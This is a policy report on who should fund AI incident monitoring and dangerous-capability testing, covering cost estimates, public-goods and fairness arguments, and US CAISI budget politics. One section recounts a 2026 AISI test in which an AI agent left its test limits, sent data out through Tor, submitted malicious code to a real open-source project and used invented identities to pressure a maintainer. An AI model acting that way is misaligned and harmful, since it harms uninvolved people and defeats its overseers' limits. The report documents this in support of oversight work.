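# Who should fund the monitoring of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities

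## What AI monitoring does, who does it and what it costs

AI monitoring means continually collecting and analysing reports of harm from AI systems, and testing models for the ability to cause severe harm. Government institutes, nonprofit organisations, testing companies and AI developers each do part of this work. It has no settled source of funding and relies on taxes, fees on developers, contracts between developers and the people who test their models, donations, and gifts of model access or computing power.

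An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes near misses because safety engineers learn a great deal from them and they are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study it cites, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer systems unaided. A model may have such a capability for a long time before anyone misuses it, so a lack of recorded incidents is poor evidence that the capability is absent.

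Here, "monitoring" covers both kinds of work. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean continuously watching what AI systems do once they are in operation. Bollinger and colleagues separate this from incident response, the emergency action that follows a confirmed loss of control, because they think a body that tried to do both would do neither well.

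### From first alert to published finding

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was testing AI agents, models that work through long tasks without a person directing each step, by having them break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The costs up to this point are mostly fixed, since security staff have to be on duty and network monitoring has to run whether or not anything happens.

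The reading took longer. Staff reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and manual expert analysis, and found 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, the agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a human maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, which makes the case a near miss. AISI then searched its archive. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the search covered around 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages. This stage requires skilled labour and some computing power for the scans.

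AISI also notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. The first public report came out on 4 August, a week after the alert. Adding the case to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, took little more than an editor's time.

The case took 87 days from alert to explanation, and most of that time went on research into why the model attacked, which nobody could have scheduled. On 23 October AISI (2026) published the second stage of the investigation, which dealt with the model's behaviour instead of the institute's security. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test in simulation and questioned the model about its scope. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that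 attacking would harm real people. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day.

A developer's own investigation can be much larger. Anthropic examined four other incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some, including those containing the fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap while assembling files for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It also signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. Few outside organizations could afford a search of that size, and any that could would still need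 the developer's logs.

### From model access to published result

A capability test begins when a developer lets outsiders use a model, often before release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off. This step depends more on the developer's goodwill than on money. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of the weeks they used to get, and that several testers often have to share one connection with a cap on its use (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the same shortages of access, information and time, and warn that these shortages make the results less rigorous.

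The evaluator also needs something to test the model on. To test cyberattack skills, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Most of the cost of such a test is salaries, but materials can be expensive too. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a properly hard cyber test would require buying zero-days, software flaws that nobody has yet published. One costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

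Some tests need people as subjects, a cost that cheaper computing does not reduce. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes giving novices a simulated version of the key steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and comparing their success. Even tests that only machines take may need human scores for comparison. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that METR collected 71 expert attempts for one of its test suites. At up to eight hours each, that is up to 568 hours of expert labour.

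Evaluators then run the tests on models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it ten attempts at The Last Ones. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts, becoming the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model averaged 16.

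The computing for this kind of work is relatively cheap. AISI limits how much a model can do in each run by counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that developers bill for. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens at about $10, and the most expensive at under $60. At that average, a suite of 78 exercises with five runs each would cost around $3,900 per model, which is less than the cost of a specialist's time for a week.

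Test runs will get more expensive. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. At the top price in the earlier study, one run of a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and every task needs several runs. An evaluator who can't afford enough tokens will publish results that make the model look safer than it is. AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably do cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, the estimate was 14 hours.

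The remaining costs are for security and for interpreting results. After the July incident, AISI began adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its test environments, and someone has to build and watch these systems. Someone also has to read the transcripts, often hundreds of pages, to judge whether a model solved a problem or stumbled through it, and then record what the result does not establish. For instance, AISI's networks had no active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

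### Who does the work

AISI is the most prominent of the government institutes. Bollinger and colleagues write that it has had more access to unreleased models than any other independent body, though developers grant that access voluntarily. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and evaluates both American and foreign models. State reporting offices are newer. California's government takes reports of certain serious incidents from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. New York's law on such reporting applies from 2027. In the European Union, national authorities and the EU AI Office share the job of receiving reports.

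Independent evaluators include METR, which tests models and investigates incidents, and Apollo Research, which specialises in the risk that a model pursues its own aims. Irregular and EquiStamp are businesses that do similar technical work, mostly in cybersecurity.

Incident databases rely on what is already public. Volunteers and editors maintain the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, while the AI Vulnerability Database concentrates on flaws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a machine-learning system to pick incidents out of the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which has documented hundreds of cases of troubling behaviour by gathering conversations users have posted online. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for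 AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases capture a fraction of all harms and over-represent dramatic events reported in English.

Developers test their own models and hold usage logs that others would like to see. They may also write the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four options for who writes them: government staff, government working with contractors, grant-funded third parties, and the companies themselves.

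### What the work should cost

The most detailed costing comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which priced the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI. Its "limited" version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and run basic tests on new models. The "equipped" version, at $84 million, would carry out every task in the plan; CAISI now has about $15 million. Four lines of work account for $52 million of the larger figure:

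- $24.6 million for developing tests and standards
- $13.7 million for running tests and following the field
- $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries
- $3.5 million for bringing technical experts into government

The rest covers management, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing.

The model uses a figure of about $350,000 per employee, for a $195,200 salary and related costs. Computing is 8% of spending on personnel and overhead. Working backwards from these figures gives around 190 staff and $5.7 million of computing in the equipped version, and around 60 staff and $1.8 million of computing in the limited one.

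The computing figure looks low. The Hugging Face article reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests once, and calculates that eight repeats, enough for statistically credible results, would cost about $320,000. An equipped CAISI could afford about eighteen such rounds of testing a year, and a limited one five. The Institute for Progress also assumes that a test can serve for many years before it needs a major update. AISI's experience in cybersecurity suggests that tests become outdated sooner, since no model could complete certain exercises in early 2025, but models could complete most of them a year later. Some of the institute's other assumptions are generous, such as charging administrators at the specialist rate, but on balance $84 million is more likely to be too low than too high.

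The other two estimates are for different work. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body to watch for AI systems escaping human control, and suggest about $50 million for its first two to three years. They base this figure on the size of comparable organisations and do not itemise it, so it is more a fundraising target than a budget. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite the third estimate, that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review the cyber-incident reports that companies must file. They expect the benefits to far exceed that cost.

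| Estimate | Amount | Per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress: limited CAISI | $26 million a year | $26 million | Basic tests and standards; about 60 staff and $1.8 million of computing (implied) |
| Institute for Progress: equipped CAISI | $84 million a year | $84 million | All the Action Plan's tasks; about 190 staff and $5.7 million of computing (implied) |
| Bollinger and colleagues: loss-of-control monitor | $50 million over two to three years | $17–25 million | Setting up an international watch on AI systems in operation |
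| CISA, cited in Bommasani and colleagues | Billions over ten years | $100 million or more | Handling mandatory cyber-incident reports |

The largest figure is for handling reports, supposedly the cheap part, because of the volume of reports involved. CISA's scheme covers critical infrastructure, including banks and utilities, whereas the California and New York laws cover only a handful of AI developers and only the most serious events. An AI reporting office with that narrower remit needs a small staff. If legislators extended the duty to every business that uses AI, or to near misses, the CISA figure would be a better guide to the cost.

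All of this monitoring costs little compared with building the models. The Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a single frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, and a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 set its threshold for regulation at $100 million in training costs. At those prices, running an equipped CAISI for a year would cost about as much as one training run. A frontier developer in 2026 trains several models a year and also pays for staff, failed experiments and the computing that serves its customers. Its total spending is therefore many times the largest budget in the table for testing its products.

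### Two kinds of money

Collecting incidents is cheap per case because the collector mostly waits for reports. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company bears a reporting cost only when something has gone wrong, and that the agency does not have to patrol companies. The American aviation scheme that Wei and Heim treat as the model for voluntary reporting has received more than two million reports since 1975, around 40,000 a year. The work needs similar funding every year to keep its statistics comparable over time. A raw count of AI incidents combines the effects of how harmful the systems are, how many people use them and how readily people report problems. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, provided the biases in the data stay stable. If an office loses half its staff for a year and then rehires them, that year's figures are no longer comparable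 with the rest, and later funding cannot fix this.

The timing of capability testing depends on when developers release models. An evaluator may have little to do on a new model for weeks and then only a few days to test it, with specialists available and computing paid for during those days. Extra money is useless for that testing once the window closes, and it may help little before then if the developer has capped the evaluator's use of the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that since companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A funder of testing therefore has to provide a reserve that evaluators can spend quickly, and has to address access separately.

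Incident monitoring and capability testing overlap somewhat, because investigating a serious incident can require the same kind of work as a capability test. The AISI paper on Mythos 5 has six authors. If all six had worked on it full time between the first report and the second, their time alone would have cost about $460,000 at the Institute for Progress's American rates. The work also depended on being able to run the model again. A reporting office funded only to handle routine reports would have had to leave that investigation to someone else, most likely the developer.

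Testing may also become more continuous. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal trials, well before release. The incidents of 2026 did occur inside tests. If evaluators start work during training, as Hobbhahn and others want, they will need staff and computing power year-round, and access throughout training.

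## Economic and fairness arguments about who should pay

Published findings about AI systems are what economists call a public good. On the usual definition, one person's use of a public good leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces this definition largely to the economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave. AISI's report on Mythos Preview meets both conditions. A bank that used the report to tighten its defences left it just as available to others, and AISI could not have made the bank pay for it once it was published.

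Other parts of monitoring fit the definition less well. An evaluator who spends a week on one model cannot spend that week on another, and a developer that commissions a test can keep the report to itself. Samuelson conceded in 1955 that many government services were a blend of public and private goods, as Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*. With monitoring, the blend depends a good deal on whether results are published, because a result that the developer keeps to itself is a private good. Test questions are a special case because developers can train models on questions they have seen, which makes the scores less meaningful. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, therefore favour publishing methods but keeping live questions secret.

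Everyone can wait for someone else to pay for a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where a few people pay and the rest benefit for free from cases where nobody pays and the good isn't provided. David Hume saw in 1739–40 that the size of the group matters. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he backs out, but a thousand people never will. By this reasoning, the handful of frontier AI developers could agree to fund monitoring much more easily than the public could.

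Free-riding explains why there is too little monitoring, but the need for so much monitoring comes from external harm, which is harm to people outside a transaction. When a developer sells a customer access to a model, someone else bears part of the risk. Developers and customers who can ignore that risk will take more of it than they would if it fell on them. For example, the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured in July 2026 had bought nothing from Anthropic and had no part in AISI's test.

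### How much monitoring to buy

Someone buying bread compares the price with their own benefit. With a public good everybody uses the same unit, so the benefits add up, and the right comparison is between the cost and the total. In 1954 Samuelson turned this into a rule: keep buying until the benefit of one more unit, summed over everyone, equals the cost of that unit. Writing MB for each party's marginal benefit (the benefit of one more unit) and MC for the marginal cost, the rule is

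MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where n is the number of people and companies that benefit.

Suppose a monitor costs $60 million a year and is worth $300 million a year to the public and $15 million a year to each of five developers, perhaps because it warns them of flaws in their own models and prevents scandals that would hurt the whole industry. The total benefit would be $375 million a year, more than six times the cost.

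No developer will spend $60 million to buy the monitor alone when its own benefit is only $15 million. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay $12 million and come out $3 million ahead. But that deal is fragile, because if one developer stays out, the other four have to pay $15 million each and only break even, while the one that stayed out gets its $15 million benefit free. If two stay out, the other three lose $5 million each. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could arrange a contract under which nobody pays unless all five sign. This would help because a developer would then gain nothing by holding out.

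Experiments suggest that such deals often fall short but are not hopeless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in laboratory games where players can pay into a shared pot, contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of the ideal total. Contributions fall as the game repeats and rise when players talk face to face. The players are typically university students playing for small stakes, so the percentages may not apply to companies with lawyers and contracts.

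In this example, a second $60 million would widen coverage, bringing each of the five developers another $5 million in benefits and the public another $100 million. The total benefit is $125 million, about twice the cost, so society should buy it. The developers would refuse to fund it even if they all acted together, because they would get only $25 million for their $60 million, with the rest of the benefit going to the public. Under Samuelson's rule, spending should stop there if a third $60 million would add less than $60 million in total benefits.

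Esposito and Zhang's mathematical model of AI testing has the same structure. A private producer of tests captures only a fraction, α, of the value the tests create for society. It invests until α times the value of additional testing equals the additional cost, so it stops too early whenever α is less than one. In their example, α is 0.04 for each of five developers and 0.2 for all five together. Esposito and Zhang expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because harder questions require scarcer and more expensive experts.

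The example's weak point is its figure for the public's benefit, which nobody can look up. Samuelson knew this. As Hammond notes, he wrote that the solution "exists" and that the problem was how to "find" it, but he never offered a workable method. Still, the conclusion can hold even if the figure is far off. The second monitor would cover its cost if it were worth only $35 million to the public, about a third of the assumed figure, and the first would be worth buying even if the public got nothing from it.

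### Four ways to split the bill

Samuelson's rule determines how much monitoring to buy, but not who should pay for it. Philosophers have debated a similar question about climate change, and according to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* they have largely converged on three principles: those who caused the problem pay, those who benefited pay, or the wealthy pay. For monitoring, a fourth candidate is the state, on the ground that it owes its citizens safety.

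The table applies all four to the $120 million cost of both monitors, which together are worth $20 million to each developer and $400 million to the public. The row for ability to pay assumes that the developers split the bill in proportion to their sales, and that one developer has half the industry's sales and the other four have an eighth each.

| Who pays | Each developer pays | Each developer's net gain | Public pays | Public's net gain |
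|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who create the risk | $24 million | −$4 million | $0 | $400 million |
| Those who benefit from monitoring | $4.8 million | $15.2 million | $96 million | $304 million |
| Those able to pay | $60 million (largest); $15 million (others) | −$40 million (largest); $5 million (others) | $0 | $400 million |
| The state | $0 | $20 million | $120 million | $280 million |

The net gain is $380 million in every row. The choice of who pays is therefore purely a matter of fairness, unless the way of paying changes how developers behave or whether anyone builds the monitors.

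### The company that creates the risk

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make this case for AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They want licensed outside bodies to check AI products and the companies behind those products to pay, because the companies introduce the risks and profit from them. In support, they cite the legal scholar Steven Shavell, who compared lawsuits with safety regulation as ways of controlling accidents.

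Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how such harm varies across companies. The regulator has to set one standard for all companies, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, those that know they could do more harm have reason to take more care.

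That incentive is weaker because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and because victims may never sue, especially if the harm is hard to trace. The company therefore takes care as though the harm were the smaller of the possible harm and its assets, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. For example, a company that has $2 billion in assets, could cause $10 billion of harm and faces a 50% chance of a lawsuit will behave as though $1 billion were at stake. Shavell concludes that using lawsuits and regulation together is generally best. In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), he adds that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

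None of this is about who should fund the inspectors, and Kalkar and colleagues stretch the argument when they write that making companies pay addresses both the companies' informational advantage and their weak incentives. A flat fee costs a careless company as much as a careful one, so it gives neither a reason to change. But the money can pay outsiders to find out what the company knows, provided the company also has to let them in, and that would narrow the gap in knowledge that hampers Shavell's regulator.

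Companies' knowledge has limits too. Anthropic's first scan of its own transcripts missed an incident. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016) points out that a whole industry may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution because no single firm has enough incentive to find out whether it is worth the cost. Shavell extended his model to a case in which only the regulator knows a factor that affects every company's risk, and an institute that tests many developers' models may well be in that position. His argument is therefore good support for monitoring by a body with access to several companies, but it is less helpful in deciding who should fund that body.

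The simpler moral argument, that people who expose others to a risk for profit should pay to monitor it, is stronger. In the table, paying for monitoring leaves each developer $4 million worse off than with no monitoring. Developers can fairly object to that loss only if they were entitled to impose the risk for free.

### When companies pass the cost on

A common objection to charging companies is that they will raise their prices and customers will pay in the end. Kalkar and colleagues say that companies should bear the cost instead of end users, and they cite the fees that drug makers pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews. But a law requiring companies to pay does not determine who bears the cost in the end.

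Who bears the cost of a fee depends largely on how it is charged. A fixed annual fee does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so a company's most profitable price stays the same and its owners bear the loss. Over several years, however, the fee can lead to higher prices if it drives out a weak company or deters a new one, because the remaining companies then face less competition.

A charge on each unit of use raises the cost of serving customers. Companies and customers share that cost, and the side that can less easily change how much it sells or buys pays more. In a competitive market, the share that customers pay is S ÷ (S + D), where S is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and D is the percentage by which demand falls. If S is 3 and D is 1, customers pay three-quarters of the charge. A monopolist with constant unit costs and a straight-line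 demand curve passes on half. A company whose close rivals are exempt can pass on very little, because its customers would switch to those rivals.

Companies can pass monitoring fees on to their customers, so the fees do not always spare users, but this is a poor reason to exempt companies from them. The sums are small. A developer with $10 billion in sales would have to raise prices by 0.24% to pass on its whole $24 million fee. It is also reasonable for customers to pay something, because the price of a risky product then includes part of the cost of monitoring it, and people who chose to use the product pay before taxpayers who did not.

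### Beneficiaries, the wealthy and the state

"Those who benefit should pay" can mean two things. In climate ethics, it refers to people who benefited from the activity that does the harm. For AI, that means developers, their investors and their customers, and Kalkar and colleagues rely on this meaning when they mention profit. In tax theory, it refers to people who benefit from the public good itself. For AI testing, Esposito and Zhang list researchers, regulators, businesses that buy AI and the public among the beneficiaries. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, add the investors and other funders who partly use test scores to decide where to put their money. Under the tax theory meaning, the public would pay 80% of the bill in the example because it gets 80% of the benefit.

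An objection to this is that most of the public's benefit is protection from harm that developers' products might do, so people would be paying to be kept safe from someone else's business. A defender can reply that the public would still be $304 million better off than with no monitoring. That is a good reason for the public to pay if nobody can make the developers pay, but it hardly justifies excusing the developers from paying.

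The tax version also faces Samuelson's problem of hidden benefits. If fees followed declared benefits, a developer could declare zero and pay nothing. It would still get the first monitor, because the benefits to everyone else come to $360 million. Economists have designed bidding schemes that reward truthful reporting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these require large side payments. Britain used a cruder solution for lighthouses, collecting dues from shipowners at the ports, where ships had to call anyway. A government could likewise attach a charge to something developers need, such as permission to sell, and set it by a rough measure such as revenue, though this would be an ordinary levy rather than a fee based on each developer's benefit.

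The closest any AI proposal comes to charging by ability to pay is the sliding scale of fees that Kalkar and colleagues borrow from the International Accord, under which clothing brands fund workplace safety for garment workers. *Introducing Climate Ethics* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, raises two difficulties with charging by wealth. If payment isn't tied to causing the problem, it is hard to say why anyone owes it, and the charge may penalise people who became able to pay by doing something worthwhile. A supermarket chain, for example, may be richer than most AI start-ups, but it has no special duty to pay for testing their models.

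The principle works better for dividing a bill among companies that already owe it because they create the risk. Even then, what a company is charged can be a poor match for the risk it creates. In Shavell's model, the company with the fewest assets has the weakest reason to be careful because it has the least to lose, and a sliding scale would charge that company the least. A discount may keep a small developer in business, but its model, if dangerous, needs as much testing as a large developer's, and the other payers have to cover the rest of the cost.

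The case for state funding is the oldest of the four. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the sovereign should maintain public works that benefit society greatly but could never repay a private builder. For AI, Esposito and Zhang call for sustained "public or quasi-public investment" in testing. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) give a further reason in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, though they were not writing about AI. When an innovation is worth more to society than to the innovator, society may benefit from finding out in advance how risky firms are and setting standards accordingly, because unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful work. Heavy fees could also discourage that work.

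However, state funding makes taxpayers subsidise an industry that could pay for its own safety. In the example, developers get $100 million of benefit for free and lose any reason to jointly fund the first monitor. Studies of public radio found that a dollar of government money displaced only 12 to 19 cents of private contributions, but listeners may give partly out of goodwill, which motivates companies less.

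The best reply is that the state is the only party in the example with a duty to count the public's $100 million, so without it nobody would buy the second monitor. That is a strong argument for the state to decide how much monitoring there should be and to compel payment, but a weaker one for using general taxes. John Stuart Mill made the same case for lighthouses in 1848 and expected the money to come from "a compulsory levy". The case for taxes is strongest when no developer is available to charge, for instance because the company that released a model has closed.

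### Paying, controlling and choosing

People who object to developers paying for tests often worry less about fairness than about evaluators going easy on a client. That risk depends on who hires the evaluator, so changing who pays may not solve it. Any funding arrangement has to settle who bears the cost, who controls the money and who chooses the evaluator, and these can be different parties.

Kalkar and colleagues describe several cases from other fields in which paying for oversight can be separate from controlling it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to review a financial firm. The firm always pays, but sometimes the regulator appoints the reviewer and sometimes the firm does. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million for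 six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and none can be ended early without the trustees' consent. Meta no longer controls the money it has paid in, but it still decides whether to add more.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require AI companies to pay for evaluations but give them no control over the money or the choice of evaluator. An administrator governed by neither the companies nor the evaluators would hold the money and assign each job to an evaluator, and a separate body would decide which evaluators qualify. Before the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused a top rating.

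Even when developers don't fund an evaluator, their control over access can undo its independence. AISI does not need developers' money, but it needs their permission to test unreleased models. A developer that can refuse permission has a say in who evaluates it.

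## Government funding from taxes

Tax-funded AI monitoring depends on five steps. A government requests the money, a legislature grants it, the monitor hires staff, developers agree to let those staff test their models, and somebody receives the results. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has had trouble at every step. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most documents about its funding use the older name, CAISI.

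### Request and appropriation

American agencies start preparing for a fiscal year long before it begins in October. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that in June 2026 Congress was still working on fiscal 2027 while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, was already planning for fiscal 2028. An official who noticed a new danger that month could expect money for it in October 2027 at the earliest, unless Congress or the agency made an exception. Models change a great deal in sixteen months. The Institute for Progress points out that the administration wrote its fiscal 2027 request for CAISI before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

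That request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. The House's draft would cut the laboratories to $725 million. Because NIST is shrinking, any increase for CAISI comes largely at the expense of other NIST research.

Congress granted CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This was a maximum, so NIST was allowed to give the centre less. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the instructions to NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and "up to $10,000,000" on CAISI.

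CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mostly helps agencies replace old computer systems. The loan brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million. But the fund is an unsteady source. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that Congress gave the fund $1 billion in 2021, took back $100 million in 2024 and provided only $5 million in 2026. In February 2024 the fund's managers began requiring agencies to repay at least half of each new loan, and in May 2025 they moved towards full repayment. Repaying half of CAISI's loan would take $5 million, or half a year's appropriation. When the House Science Committee debated CAISI in June 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren offered an amendment on reimbursing loans, then withdrew it.

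The two-year loan ended on 30 September 2026. Unless some of the money was left over, CAISI's funding then fell by about a third, two months after AI agents attacked real software projects during AISI's tests.

By early December Congress had not agreed on a budget for fiscal 2027, and agencies were running on a stopgap law that mostly kept spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. The House had passed three of the twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by the law firm Akin. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) thought another stopgap most likely, possibly until 31 March, but a missed deadline would mean the year's third lapse in funding. In a lapse, federal employees whose salaries depend on the missing money generally have to stop work unless it protects life or property.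 If officials decided that model testing did not qualify, CAISI would not test models released during the lapse.

A late increase is also hard to use. If Congress granted the full $28 million at the end of March, CAISI would have spent about $5 million in the first half of the fiscal year and have $23 million left for the second. It would then need to spend more than four times as fast. NIST's research money usually stays available for a second year, which eases the problem, but a manager still can't safely offer someone a job in October with money that may arrive in April.

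Congress can separately pass a law authorising an agency to receive a certain sum. Such a law gives the agency a firmer legal footing and gives its supporters a figure to cite when arguing for funding, but it provides no money. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which the House Science Committee approved 29–0 in June, would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is twice the current appropriation but $8 million less than the administration's request.

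The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted $100 million for CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another, compatible reason: a procedural rule stops bills from authorising more than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure but told colleagues that he did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

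NIST's leaders share responsibility for the shortage with Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that they can decide how to spend roughly 70% of the agency's main research account. Moving $18 million to CAISI, enough to reach the administration's target, would take about 2% of the 2026 laboratory budget.

### Staff and access

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry. He hoped to attract them for "tours of duty". The Institute for Progress based its cost estimate on the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and it expects that senior researchers would need special hiring rules that allow higher salaries. At its estimate of about $350,000 per employee, $10 million pays for 28 people and nothing else. H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.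 Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, but he withdrew that one too.

Short postings suit people who want to serve for a year or two without giving up a career in industry. But some testers will then expect to return to a developer whose models they have tested, which gives them a reason not to upset it. A ban on hiring from developers would prevent this, but it would rule out many of the people who understand the models best.

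The administration's treatment of CAISI's directors has probably made recruitment harder. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. In November the head of NIST was also acting as CAISI's director. Specialists considering a large pay cut to join must weigh whether the job will last and whether a former employer will count against them.

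CAISI needs models to test, but no law obliges American developers to provide them, so it relies on voluntary agreements, which the government can unsettle. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told it to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

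Access doesn't guarantee influence either. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but that its findings had little effect on the decision. The main argument was between presidential advisers and cabinet members. Transformer also found that the safety documents for these models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Developers write these documents and may leave out work that CAISI did in private, but the documents are one of the few public signs of what each institute contributes.

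### The order to stop publishing

In early June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The halt was to last while the government carried out an executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on 2 June. CAISI kept testing models for the government, but AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found in November that it had still not resumed publication.

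The White House did not explain the decision in its public replies. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that "the entire administration is working closely together". In that statement, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. In November the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned.

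The executive order described in Budd (2026), a Republican senator's letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

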